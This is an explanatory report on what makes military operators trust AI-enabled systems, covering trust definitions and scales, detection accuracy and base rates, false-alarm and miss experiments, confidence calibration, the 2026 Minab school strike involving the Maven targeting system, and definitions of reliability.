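# What makes operators trust AI-enabled military systems: accuracy, reliability, autonomy and expected performance

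## What trust in a military AI system means and how it is measured

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI), software that does work that would otherwise need human perception or judgement, to find targets in imagery, plan operations and steer vehicles and aircraft. The service members who operate these systems must decide how far to depend on them, sometimes in seconds and with lives at stake. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have treated that decision largely as a question of trust since the 1980s. Defence ministries have adopted the term too. For example, the US Department of Defense's strategy for responsible AI makes "Warfighter Trust" one of its tenets (Mezzacappa et al., 2025).

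What makes operators trust a system more or less can differ from what makes it deserve their trust, though the two are easily confused. For example, a better screen layout can raise trust without improving the system's accuracy, and an excellent system can go unused because its crew had a bad week with an earlier version.

### Three kinds of system

*Trusting machine intelligence* (Mayer, 2023) divides military AI into data analysis, autonomous systems and decision support. These categories are useful because an operator risks something different with each.

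A target recogniser analyses data by labelling objects in sensor images, such as vehicles in drone footage. The US military set up a team in 2017 to apply AI to imagery for this kind of work. A decision-support system recommends or ranks options and leaves the decision to a human. In Mosaic Warfare, a concept from the US defence research agency DARPA, software proposes courses of action based on its information about the available forces, and a commander chooses among them. An autonomous aircraft or weapon carries out part of the task itself. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) describes the US Air Force's Skyborg programme as a plan to fly cheap drones with fighter jets, so that sensors could travel ahead of the crewed aircraft and the force could accept losing some of the drones.

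Mayer argues that misplaced trust is more dangerous in autonomous systems than in data analysis, and most dangerous in decision support. He ranks decision support highest, even though a planning aid cannot kill as a weapon can, because a commander who accepts a machine-generated plan also depends on the autonomous units that will execute it and on the algorithms that processed the sensor data.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

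Trust is an operator's attitude that a system will perform as expected when a failure would expose the operator to harm. This definition comes from Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, which defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, call Lee and See's definition the most widespread in AI research. Because the definition requires vulnerability, someone who uses a system but would lose nothing if it failed is not trusting it, even if they have opinions about it.

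An operator relies on a system by using it or following its output. Lee and See describe reliance as the last step in a sequence. Beliefs about the system shape the operator's attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention to rely on it, and the operator acts on that intention if circumstances allow.

Circumstances often keep operators' reliance on a system from matching their trust in it. A soldier who thinks a recogniser is worthless may still run every sighting through it and act on the label because a commander ordered him to. Another soldier may trust the same recogniser but not use it because she is busy with three radios and has no time to open the software. An observer who inferred trust from use would wrongly conclude that the first soldier trusts the recogniser and the second does not. Lee and See describe the busy operator's case, as well as operators who find the effort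 of engaging the automation greater than its benefit. Porter and Fealing (2022), in *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems*, add people who hand over a task because it bores them, or because they could not manage it alone whatever the quality of the help.

Trustworthiness consists of the properties of a system that would justify trust, whether or not anyone trusts it. *Developing AI Trust* (Razin and Alexander, 2024) distinguishes trust from trustworthiness for people who test AI systems. Scharowski and colleagues further distinguish actual trustworthiness from the trustworthiness that a user perceives. A tester can establish actual trustworthiness without an operator present.

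Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can actually do in the conditions at hand. Lee and See plot trust against the system's capability, with calibrated trust along the diagonal. Points above the diagonal represent overtrust, which leads to misuse, and points below it represent distrust, which leads to disuse. Their examples are civilian. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a malfunctioning navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them.

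An operator's trust can match a system's capability on average and still be of little use, so Lee and See add two more properties. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. An operator who trusts a good recogniser and a mediocre one about equally has poor resolution. Specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment. If a recogniser handles tanks well but trucks badly, or works at noon but fails at dusk, the operator needs a separate level of trust for each case, because a single level for the whole system will be misleading in at least some of them.

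Two further terms, automation bias and algorithm aversion, describe errors of behaviour. Automation bias is following a system's wrong output, or failing to act because the system gave no alert. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), a study of explainable AI (XAI), uses the standard terms for these, commission errors and omission errors respectively. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a system's output although it is correct or likely to be better than the alternative. Either error can come from a badly calibrated attitude, but also from fatigue, orders or a shortage of time.

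### What trust rests on

Lee and See divide the evidence available to an operator into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the system does and has done, including its reliability, predictability and ability at the task. Process is how the system works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the operator is using it as they intended. For an image recogniser, the performance evidence might be its hit rate in last month's exercise, the process evidence might be a briefing on which features of an image it uses to choose a label, and the purpose evidence might be a note that the developers trained it on images of desert terrain in daylight.

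Operators also use one kind of evidence to infer another. A run of good results suggests to them that the system's method is sound, and knowing the method lets them guess how the system will perform where nobody has tried it. Lee and See conclude that trust based on only one kind of evidence tends to be fragile, though they draw here on research about trust between people. Their reasoning applies reasonably well to machines, because a soldier who knows only that the recogniser has worked so far has no other reason to trust it the first time it fails.

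Testers can measure performance through correct labels, failures per hour and the spread of results over repeated runs. They can check purpose against documents, since the mission either falls within the conditions the designers specified or does not. Process is harder to assess. *Trust in AI* (Balis and O'Neill, 2022), a paper for the Royal United Services Institute in London, contrasts rule-based AI, whose logic people can explain, with neural networks, which learn patterns from data and cope better with incomplete information but lack that clarity. Testers can at least probe a neural network from outside. Ventura and colleagues did something similar when they showed some participants that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change a skin-cancer classifier's prediction, although the lesion was the same.

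Hoff and Bashir (2015) divided trust differently, by its source. Dispositional trust is a person's enduring tendency to trust automation, independent of any particular system. Zhang et al., who based a study of automated vehicles on this model, list culture, age and gender among its influences. Situational trust varies with the circumstances, especially the mission and the operator's state. Pearson et al. (2016) tested two such circumstances, workload and perceived risk. Learned trust comes from the operator's experience of the system and what they have heard about it, so it reflects measurable performance only as far as they have seen that performance or received an honest account of it.

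The evidence on people's disposition to trust AI is mixed. Konaev and colleagues cite a survey of 18,000 adults in which 70 per cent of respondents in China said that they trusted AI, compared with 25 per cent in the United States. They also cite earlier research on attitudes to robots in which American participants were the most positive. Both results date from 2021 or before, and neither is a good guide to how an allied headquarters would behave. A trusting disposition also does not necessarily make an operator careless. Lee and See discuss a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which participants used automation of constant reliability. Those who scored high on a measure of potential complacency caught 53.4 per cent of its failures, compared with 18.7 per cent for low scorers.

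### Whether anyone can trust equipment

Recent military studies define trust by performance alone. Konaev and colleagues define it as a person's confidence that the system's conclusions are reliable and that it can do its assigned tasks. Balis and O'Neill define it as positive expectations of the AI's behaviour, without assuming that the AI has a motive.

Some scholars object that a soldier's dependence on a machine is not trust, because trust between people includes a belief in the other person's goodwill. A rifle that jams has not betrayed the soldier in the way a friend might. If a machine has no intentions, "reliance" or "confidence" would be the more accurate word. Balis and O'Neill set out this view and cite Joanna Bryson, who went further in 2018 and argued that nobody needs to trust an AI, because people can engineer it for accountability and hold humans responsible when it fails.

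They reply partly by appealing to usage, since people already say they trust a system when they mean that they count on it. Counting on a system also clearly exposes people to risk, the element common to most definitions of trust. Experiments on vocabulary give the reply some support. In *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) had 120 members of a university community rate how closely various words relate to trust or distrust, either in general, between people or toward automated systems. Three of the top five words for automated systems, "trustworthy", "loyalty" and "reliability", were also in the top five for people. These ratings show how English speakers use the word "trust", but they don't show that a machine can be loyal.

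The objection is right on one point, which is that where goodwill matters, it belongs to people. Balis and O'Neill accept that operators are often trusting the system's provider as well as the system. A pilot who wonders whether the manufacturer buried a bad test result doubts a human motive, and more flight hours will not settle that doubt. Bryson's proposal of accountability after a crash may discipline the contractor, but it comes too late for the pilot, who had to decide beforehand whether to leave the controls alone. Performance-based trust is what matters for that decision, whatever it is called.

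### Asking operators

Most researchers measure trust by questionnaire, most often with the scale that Jian and colleagues built for the US Air Force and published in 2000. Earlier questionnaires were based on theory, and Jian and colleagues wanted to base theirs on data. They collected 138 words from dictionaries, thesauri and older questionnaires, then had seven graduate students of linguistics or English sort them and write their own descriptions of trust. Next, 120 people rated how strongly the remaining 96 words related to trust or distrust, and another 30 people judged the similarity of every pair among the 30 most strongly related words. The researchers used cluster analysis, which groups items by similarity, to derive twelve statements that respondents rate from 1 to 7, including "The system is dependable", "I am wary of the system" and "The system behaves in an underhanded manner".

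The scale has known weaknesses. Its developers tested individual words but published a scale made of sentences, and *Trust in Automation* (HRI Scale Database, 2025) points out that they did not report how they turned the words into sentences. Some items assume the machine has intentions, which an operator may find strange to rate in a sonar. The longest dispute is over how to interpret the total score. Jian and colleagues found that ratings of trust and distrust for automated systems were almost perfect opposites (a correlation of −0.95) and concluded that one dimension was enough. Scharowski and colleagues tested this with 1,485 people who watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI, and found that separate scores for trust and distrust fitted the answers acceptably, while a single dimension fitted poorly. The Army Research Laboratory (2024) has also re-analysed human–machine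 trust data with a two-factor version. The difference matters to a commander because a crew can be both confident in a system and wary of it, and averaging the two hides the wariness.

Even so, the scale detects differences in system quality. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025), a validation study led from Australia's national science agency, 270 people read about a self-driving car, a virtual assistant or a medical app that performed well or badly. The good versions scored 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations higher, a very large gap. The study also produced a three-item short form, because stopping someone mid-task to answer twelve questions affects the trust being measured.

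In 2020 the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that advises the US government, published the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST), a scale designed with military users in mind. None of its nine items concerns deceit or underhandedness. Four cover understanding ("I understand the system's limitations"), and five cover performance ("The system performs consistently", "I am rarely surprised by how the system responds"). These two groups match Lee and See's process and performance fairly well. But the understanding items measure what operators think they understand, so an operator who is wrong about the system's limitations can sincerely give the highest rating.

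### Watching operators

Researchers can also measure trust by recording behaviour instead of asking questions. Konaev and colleagues mention tracking whether users take a system's advice or comply with its requests, as well as physiological signals such as brain activity and facial expression. Balis and O'Neill report that DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme was working on objective measures of pilots' trust in AI during dogfights.

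| Behaviour | What the researcher counts | What the count leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing | Final answers that match the system's | Whether the operator would have given that answer anyway |
| Switching | Changes to the system's answer after the operator has first given another | Whether the change was for the better |
| Checking | Looks at the raw image or another source before acting | Whether doubt or standing procedure prompted the look |
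| Taking over | Times the operator stops the automation and works by hand | Whether distrust, high stakes or idle hands prompted it |

Scharowski and colleagues point out that if trust is an attitude, a study that records only behaviour has not measured trust. Behaviour is still no less important to measure, because in an engagement the operator's attitude has consequences only through the operator's actions.

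### Why the answers and the actions disagree

Porter and Fealing compared TOAST scores with people's actual choices about whether to use an automated aid. The final data covered 294 online volunteers, who sorted live cartridges from empty casings in an imaginary factory that supplied soldiers. They could sort by hand or use the aid, Helper, which was right 90 per cent of the time for some participants and 60 per cent for others. In the last phase, they chose before each block of four items, and the penalty for each error ranged from 1 to 100 points. As the penalty rose, the share who sorted by hand increased from 56 per cent to about two thirds. Participants' final TOAST scores were unrelated to their choices (correlation −0.03).

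Porter and Fealing correlated the scores with the slope of each person's choices against the penalty, which measures how sharply the person abandoned Helper as the penalty for errors rose. Someone who used Helper in every block and someone who never used it would both have a slope of zero. The scores therefore failed to predict sensitivity to stakes, but whether they would have predicted how much people used Helper remains fairly open. Participants also earned only a dollar or two and risked at most a small bonus, which is little vulnerability by Lee and See's standard.

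The Australian validation study seems to suggest the opposite. When its statistical models included trust scores, they explained over 70 per cent of the variation in people's intentions to use the system, and trust was the only predictor that remained significant. But participants were stating their intentions about a system in a short story, in the same sitting as they rated their trust. They also faced no orders, workload or time pressure that could have weakened the link between the two.

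A questionnaire also produces one general judgement, but operators decide whether to rely on a system case by case. Imagine a recogniser that labels 100 images as "tank" or "no tank" and gets 90 right. Two operators each accept 90 labels and overrule 10. One overrules exactly the 10 mistakes and finishes with 100 correct answers. The other overrules 10 correct labels, accepts all the mistakes and finishes with 80. Their agreement rates are identical, and their trust scores could be too. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews experiments that try to measure this difference. It defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly, and reports recent evidence that trust measurements do not show whether people have this ability. The review kept 22 studies from 729 search results, all with objective measures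 of appropriate reliance. Twenty of them used novices, so there is little evidence about trained operators.

Most of the 22 experiments had participants answer first, then see the AI's advice, then answer again. This design shows whether the advice changed an answer or only matched it, but it also changes how people use the advice. Ventura and colleagues cite earlier work in which committing to a judgement before seeing the advice reduced over-reliance. An operator who sees the AI's advice from the start may therefore follow it more readily than these experiments suggest.

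Respondents may not be able to report trust as something distinct. In Ventura and colleagues' experiment, 418 people in Britain each judged 15 skin-lesion predictions and struggled to separate their trust in a prediction from its trustworthiness or likely accuracy. If operators have the same difficulty, their trust scores are largely estimates of accuracy, which would be easy to check against the system's actual accuracy.

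A trust score cannot show whether trust is too high unless it is compared with how often the system fails. Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) suggest in *How Much Trust is Enough?* that people who answer "I trust it completely" may be overtrusting, and that moderate to high trust is the better target. Treating complete trust as a warning sign is sensible, but the target doesn't work as a rule, because the same moderate score is too low for a system that almost never errs in the conditions where it is used and too high for one that fails a third of the time.

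Checking whether trust is calibrated requires a correct answer to compare against, which not every military system's task has. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that calibration makes sense for well-defined problems but not where the goals and options are themselves uncertain. A target recogniser's output can often be checked, because the object either was a tank or was not. A recommended course of action mostly cannot, because nobody sees how the rejected plans would have gone. An autonomous aircraft falls in between, since observers can score its landing but may disagree about its choice of tactics.

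## Accuracy: what a percentage tells an operator and what it hides

Accuracy is how often a system's outputs are correct on a stated set of cases. A single percentage does not show what kinds of errors the system made or what mix of cases it was tested on. A recogniser that labels 90 of 100 images correctly may have missed ten tanks, reported ten that were not there, or done some of each. A crew that has to act on its labels needs to know which errors it made.

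### Four outcomes

A detector examines a case and either alerts or stays silent. An alert is a hit if the target is there and a false alarm if it is not. Silence is a miss if the target is there and a correct rejection if it is not. Testers count these outcomes and calculate:

- Accuracy = (hits + correct rejections) / all cases
- Sensitivity = hits / (hits + misses)
- Specificity = correct rejections / (correct rejections + false alarms)
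- Share of alerts that are right = hits / (hits + false alarms)

Sensitivity is the proportion of real targets the detector finds, and specificity is the proportion of harmless objects it does not flag. Precision is the proportion of its alerts that are correct, and military officers tend to want it high.

Suppose a drone films 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are missile launchers. Its detector has 90 per cent sensitivity and 95 per cent specificity, so it finds 18 of the 20 launchers and wrongly flags 49 of the 980 other vehicles.

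| | Launchers (20) | Other vehicles (980) |
|---|---|---|
| Alert (67) | 18 hits | 49 false alarms |
| Silence (933) | 2 misses | 931 correct rejections |

The detector is right about 949 of 1,000 vehicles, so its accuracy is 94.9 per cent. But only 18 of its 67 alerts, or about 27 per cent, are for launchers. A detector that never alerted would be right about 980 vehicles and score 98 per cent, but it would find no launchers.

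Precision is low here because the base rate, the share of cases where the target is present, is low. There are 49 harmless vehicles for every launcher, so a 5 per cent error rate on the harmless ones produces more false alarms than hits. At a depot where 500 of the 1,000 vehicles are launchers, the same detector would give 450 hits and 25 false alarms. Almost 95 per cent of its alerts would be right, although its overall accuracy would be lower, at 92.5 per cent. An operator who compared only the two accuracy figures would trust the alerts less at the depot, where they are more often right.

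The detector still works well as a filter on the road with 20 launchers. It cuts the number of vehicles somebody must look at from 1,000 to 67, and only 2 of the 933 it doesn't flag are launchers. But a crew that fired on every alert would hit harmless vehicles nearly three times out of four.

Targets are normally rare outside the laboratory. When hazards are rare, a designer who wants few misses must accept many false alarms, as Wickens and Colcombe point out in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, a 2007 study of warnings about nearby aircraft. They cite air traffic control systems in which well over half of the conflict alarms may be false.

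### When an alert is good enough to act on

Whether 27 per cent is good enough depends on what the crew would do with the alert and how bad each mistake would be. Let p be the probability that the alert is right, C_false the loss from acting on a false alarm, and C_miss the loss from leaving a real target alone. Let the loss from a correct decision be zero.

If the crew acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. If it holds back, it is wrong with probability p, and its expected cost is p × C_miss. Acting is the cheaper choice when

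(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If a commander considers a false strike nine times as bad as a missed launcher, a strike is justified only when the probability that the target is a launcher is at least 9 / (9 + 1), or 0.9. An alert from the drone's detector leaves that probability far below 0.9. If a missed launcher counts as one unit of harm, the expected harm after an alert is about 6.6 for striking and 0.27 for holding back. For 90 per cent of its alerts to be correct, the detector could raise at most two false alarms among the 980 harmless vehicles, a specificity of 99.8 per cent.

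A second detector helps less than one might expect. Suppose it is as accurate as the first, makes its mistakes independently and also flags the vehicle. Both detectors would flag about 16.2 of the 20 launchers and 2.45 of the 980 other vehicles, so a double alert would be right about 87 per cent of the time, still just under the threshold. Two detectors trained on the same images probably share some of their mistakes, so their double alerts would be right less often than that.

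The threshold depends on the action. Sending the drone lower for another look does little harm if the alert is false. If failing to look at a real launcher is nine times as bad as a wasted look, the threshold is 10 per cent, so an alert with a 27 per cent chance of being right can justify a closer look but not a missile strike.

A commander can use the formula without putting exact values on civilian deaths or a missed launcher, because it needs only the ratio between them, and often only a rough one. To justify striking on a 27 per cent alert, the commander would have to judge a missed launcher at least 2.7 times as bad as a false strike. A crew defending a city from a launcher about to fire might make that judgment, but a crew checking vehicles on a civilian road would struggle to justify it. The formula is less help when the crew has more than two options, such as waiting for an hour,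 because waiting has its own drawbacks and may bring better information.

### Why false alarms and misses damage trust differently

A designer can usually reduce a detector's misses by letting it alert on weaker evidence, but this causes more false alarms. Requiring stronger evidence has the opposite effect. Researchers have asked which error operators tolerate better, because operators can behave quite differently with two systems of the same accuracy.

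Most of the experiments use Meyer's 2001 distinction between compliance and reliance. Compliance is acting on an alert. Reliance, in Meyer's narrow sense, is relaxing when there is no alert, which is only part of what it means to rely on a system. In theory, false alarms should weaken compliance because they make alerts less informative, and misses should weaken narrow reliance because they make the absence of an alert less informative.

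In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) tested this by tracking pilots' eyes. Thirty-nine student pilots flew a simulated drone, searched for ground targets and watched gauges for ten system failures. Of the four groups, one had no aid, one had an aid that never erred, and two had aids described as 60 per cent reliable. One of these two aids gave three false alarms and missed one failure, while the other gave one false alarm and missed three failures.

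When an alert sounded at a busy moment, pilots with the perfect aid looked at the gauges after 4.5 seconds and pilots with the miss-prone aid after 4.0. Pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid took 16 seconds, nearly as long as the 19 seconds unaided pilots took to notice a failure. At quiet times, the miss-prone group spent 18.6 per cent of their viewing time on the gauges, compared with 5.7 per cent for the perfect aid and 13 per cent for no aid. These results roughly match what Meyer's theory predicts for each kind of error. Both imperfect aids also made pilots worse at detecting failures in busy periods. Unaided pilots detected 92 per cent of failures, the miss-prone group 58 per cent and the false-alarm-prone group 42 per cent, even though the false-alarm-prone aid had announced nearly all of them.

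Three errors against one is a small difference, and Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested a much larger one in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, a US Army-funded technical report whose journal version appeared in 2007. Thirty-two students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge that took mental arithmetic to read. Half of the 80 test trials contained a failure. Two groups had aids that were right on 48 of the 80 trials (60 per cent) but made opposite kinds of error, and the researchers told participants which kind to expect. The other groups had a perfect aid or none.

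| | Aid that gave false alarms | Aid that missed failures |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 72, of which 40 were right | 8, all right |
| Silences | 8, all right | 72, of which 40 were right |
| Agreement with correct alerts | 93% | 100% |
| Agreement with false alarms | 35% | None occurred |
| Agreement with correct silence | 92% | 82% |
| Agreement with misses | None occurred | 5% |
| Response time after a true alert | 1.69 seconds | 0.37 seconds |

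Participants whose aid missed failures reacted to its rare alerts as fast as those with the perfect aid (0.41 seconds). They distrusted the aid only when it gave no alert, and they caught nearly all the failures it missed. Participants whose aid gave false alarms responded more slowly to true alerts than people with no aid did to the same failures (0.91 seconds), probably because they checked the gauge first. Even so, they accepted about a third of the false alarms.

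The false alarms also worsened participants' tracking even before any alert sounded, which Meyer's theory does not predict. This aid never missed a failure, so participants could have ignored the gauge until an alert, but their poorer tracking suggests that they were watching it anyway. Their tracking error averaged 243, compared with 182 for the miss-prone group and roughly 100 to 130 for the others. The difference between the two groups with faulty aids was not statistically significant, but the false-alarm group was also clearly worse at detecting failures. Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms damage both compliance and reliance, while misses seem to damage only reliance.

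Dixon and colleagues suggest that a false alarm is easier to notice than a miss, because it interrupts people and they can see at once that it was wrong. People may then decide that the aid is generally bad, without distinguishing false alarms from misses. Another possibility is that participants looked at the gauge early to prepare for the next alert, since one came on nine trials out of ten. The researchers doubt this, because the extra looking did not make responses faster.

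Wickens and Colcombe's results point partly the other way. Their student pilots tracked a target while watching for conflicts with other aircraft, helped by an alert that was 75 per cent reliable. In one experiment the alert made ten misses and ten false alarms across 80 aircraft, and in another four misses and 16 false alarms. With more false alarms, pilots complied with the alert less, but they judged conflicts more accurately and tracked better. The researchers conclude that some extra false alarms are worth accepting to avoid misses.

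The precision of the alerts may explain much of the disagreement. In Wickens and Colcombe's second experiment, 72 per cent of alerts were right (42 of 58), compared with 56 per cent (40 of 72) in Dixon and colleagues' study. Aircraft conflicts also become easier to judge as the aircraft get closer, so a pilot who hesitates over an alert can judge it better. However, targets were not rare in either experiment. The drone detector's alerts are right 27 per cent of the time, and these experiments give little reason to expect a crew to keep taking them seriously.

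Operators can also trust a system more or less than it deserves because they see some of its errors and not others. An analyst who opens all 67 of the drone's alerts sees all 49 false alarms. Nobody checks the 933 cases where the drone raised no alert, so the two missed launchers may never be discovered. A detector tuned to raise fewer alerts would miss more launchers, but it would also annoy the analyst less and might well earn more trust.

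Correcting a system's mistakes seems to have a similar effect. In Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan's *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (2026), people reviewed a simulated object detector. Those who adjusted the boxes it drew around objects trusted it less, and thought it less accurate, than those who only marked its answers right or wrong. Everyone thought it got worse over time, though its accuracy never changed. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a system that sorted texts by topic, where the corrections were partly a matter of opinion, people thought it improved, though its accuracy was again constant. Military analysts who correct boxes on drone imagery do work much like the first task, so their impressions of accuracy need checking against a count of the system's actual errors.

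### Confidence scores

A plain alert looks the same whether the system has detected a clearly visible launcher or a blurred shape under a tree. Many recognisers also attach a confidence score, a number from 0 to 1 meant to show how likely the label is to be right. An operator could strike only when the score exceeds a threshold based on the consequences of error, such as 0.9, but this works only if the scores are calibrated.

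Scores are calibrated when they match the frequency of correct outputs, so about 90 per cent of alerts scored at 0.9 should be right. Testers check this by grouping outputs with similar scores and comparing each group's average score with the share that was right. Suppose 100 alerts score 0.9 and 70 are right, while another 100 score 0.6 and 60 are right. The first group's scores are 0.2 too high and the second group's are exact, so the average gap, which engineers call the expected calibration error, is 0.1. The average doesn't show that all the error is in the higher-scoring group, which a crew is most likely to act on.

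A system's calibrated scores make it easier for an operator to have calibrated trust, which means trusting each output as much as it deserves. But the operator may still ignore the scores.

Calibration alone does not make a detector useful, either. Because 2 per cent of the vehicles on the road are launchers, a detector that scored every vehicle 0.02 would be perfectly calibrated, but it would find no launchers. Useful scores must also differ between launchers and other vehicles.

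Scores can also stop being calibrated when the base rate changes. Suppose developers calibrate a detector on images in which half the vehicles are launchers. On those images, a score of 0.9 means odds of nine to one that the vehicle is a launcher. On a road with 49 other vehicles for every launcher, the odds shrink by a factor of 49, to 9 to 49, and the same score means a probability of about 16 per cent. This holds even if the vehicles look exactly as they did in the test images. A crew that compared the displayed 0.9 with a threshold of 0.9 would be making a serious mistake, and nothing on the screen would reveal it. New terrain or weather can make the calibration even worse.

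Evidence that graded alerts help busy operators is mixed. Wickens and Colcombe also tested a version of their warning with a middle level for uncertain cases. In their first experiment, 30 of the 37 aircraft at the top level (81 per cent) and 10 of the 21 at the middle level (48 per cent) were real conflicts, so the level did indicate how likely a conflict was. But the pilots did no better overall than with a simple alert. They responded faster than with the simple alert when the tracking task was easy, and more slowly when it was hard. But an earlier experiment by Sorkin and colleagues, which Wickens and Colcombe cite, found that graded alerts did help when tracking was hard.

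Operators may also mistake a detailed recommendation for a confident one. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, warn that generative models produce articulate recommendations with precise coordinates and ranked targets, which can lead operators to defer to them too much. The coordinates can be exact to the metre even if the building there is no longer what the file describes.

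### Whose accuracy

An accuracy figure for a targeting system could describe at least three things. A classifier is accurate if it labels images correctly. Data are accurate if the records that people and software use match the world today. A whole targeting chain, from the first intelligence report to the explosion, is accurate if the weapon hits the intended target and that target is what the commander believed it to be.

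Even a perfect classifier can't make up for bad data. If a target list has correct records for 99 per cent of its 1,000 fixed sites, ten sites are wrong, however good the image recognition is. The usual test may not reveal these errors. If testers take their correct answers from the same outdated records, they will mark a classifier correct when it repeats an error. Extra reviewers don't help much if they consult those records too, just as two detectors trained on the same images are worth less than two independent ones.

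### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. A United Nations mission counted 157 dead, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The American broadcaster KEYT reported that Iranian state media put the figure at 168 children and 14 adults.

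US forces were using the Maven Smart System, targeting software from Palantir. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes it as a data-fusion and decision-support program that officials said they used to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that personnel plan strikes in Maven by clicking and dragging, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes. Maven also uses large language models, including Anthropic's Claude, to scan and summarise documents. O'Connor reports that the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help.

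The reports largely agree that the data were wrong. The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound, and US databases still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from officials familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry. Satellite images had shown dividing walls, separate entrances and a playground for years, and some analysts had noticed, but nobody entered the change in the main targeting database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, dates one analyst's note to 2019 and attributes the failure to systems that did not exchange information.

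The targeting platform may even have given a warning. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* says three sources told CNN that staff, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated alerts to re-verify old intelligence. If so, the alerts were right and staff failed to act on them. They may have learned to dismiss alerts because so many were needless, as in the false-alarm experiments, or they may have had no time. We can't tell which without knowing how many alerts the platform gave and how many were justified.

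AI's role is in dispute. In March, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign told Albergotti that human analysts were to blame. They said the compound was probably on a list of fixed targets that the US had compiled over decades, and that the military used AI mostly for unknown or moving targets. Software that compares old and new satellite images might have caught the change, but it was unclear whether anyone had asked for that check. Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a reprint from The New York Times, adds that Claude does not directly create targets.

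Later accounts give the software a larger role. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command, which ran the US campaign, used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first day. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site. In Chennamkulath's summary, the officials list heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems among the causes, along with outdated intelligence, a wrong classification and compressed timelines. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision.

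These accounts are largely compatible. Analysts could have left a stale entry in the database, Maven could have recommended the site because of that entry, and a human could have approved it without time to check again. This explanation is unproven, but if it is right, every classifier could have worked correctly and the recommendation still would have been wrong because it relied on an incorrect record. The practical question would then be why nobody compared the record with a recent image before the strike, rather than whether to blame "the AI" or "the humans".

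The Pentagon's report could settle much of this, but O'Connor found it still unreleased on 26 November. KEYT reported that investigators submitted findings to Central Command in April, and that an official attributed the later delay to the need to examine failures going back years. In May the head of Central Command said the inquiry was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In July the Associated Press (2026) found that the Trump administration had yet to accept blame directly. By October, senior officials intended to withhold the report until after the midterm elections, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026). Public knowledge of the causes therefore comes mostly from anonymous officials, often at second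 hand.

Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). That could help if the software compares records with current images, but much less if it only compares records with each other. Measuring the accuracy of the whole chain would also require checking after each strike what the weapon hit. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that without such assessments nobody can say whether AI tools are making things better or worse.

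## Reliability: whether the system performs the same way every time

Reliability is the probability that a system keeps performing as required for a stated period under stated conditions. Accuracy describes how often a system was right on a set of cases, but a crew also needs to know whether the system will remain accurate throughout the mission.

If a drone's navigation software fails about once in every 100 flying hours, at a constant rate, the chance of completing a flight of t hours without a failure is e^(−t/100). That is 99 per cent for one hour, 90 per cent for ten hours and 37 per cent for 100 hours. A claim that the software is "99 per cent reliable" therefore needs to include the flight time, and the figure may fall sharply where an enemy jams the satellite signals that the software uses. Aviation regulators also define reliability over flying time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent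 Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a US target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

Robustness is how well a system maintains its performance when conditions differ from the stated ones. Predictability is how well an operator can foresee what the system will do, including when it will fail. Consistency is narrower than reliability. A consistent system does the same thing every time in the same conditions, whether or not it is right.

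A rangefinder that always reads 20 metres too long is consistent, but if the gunner needs readings within five metres, its reliability is zero because it is never accurate enough. A gunner who knows about the fault can subtract 20 metres. Another rangefinder might be right on average but have errors scattered up to 20 metres either way, so the gunner could not correct any single reading.

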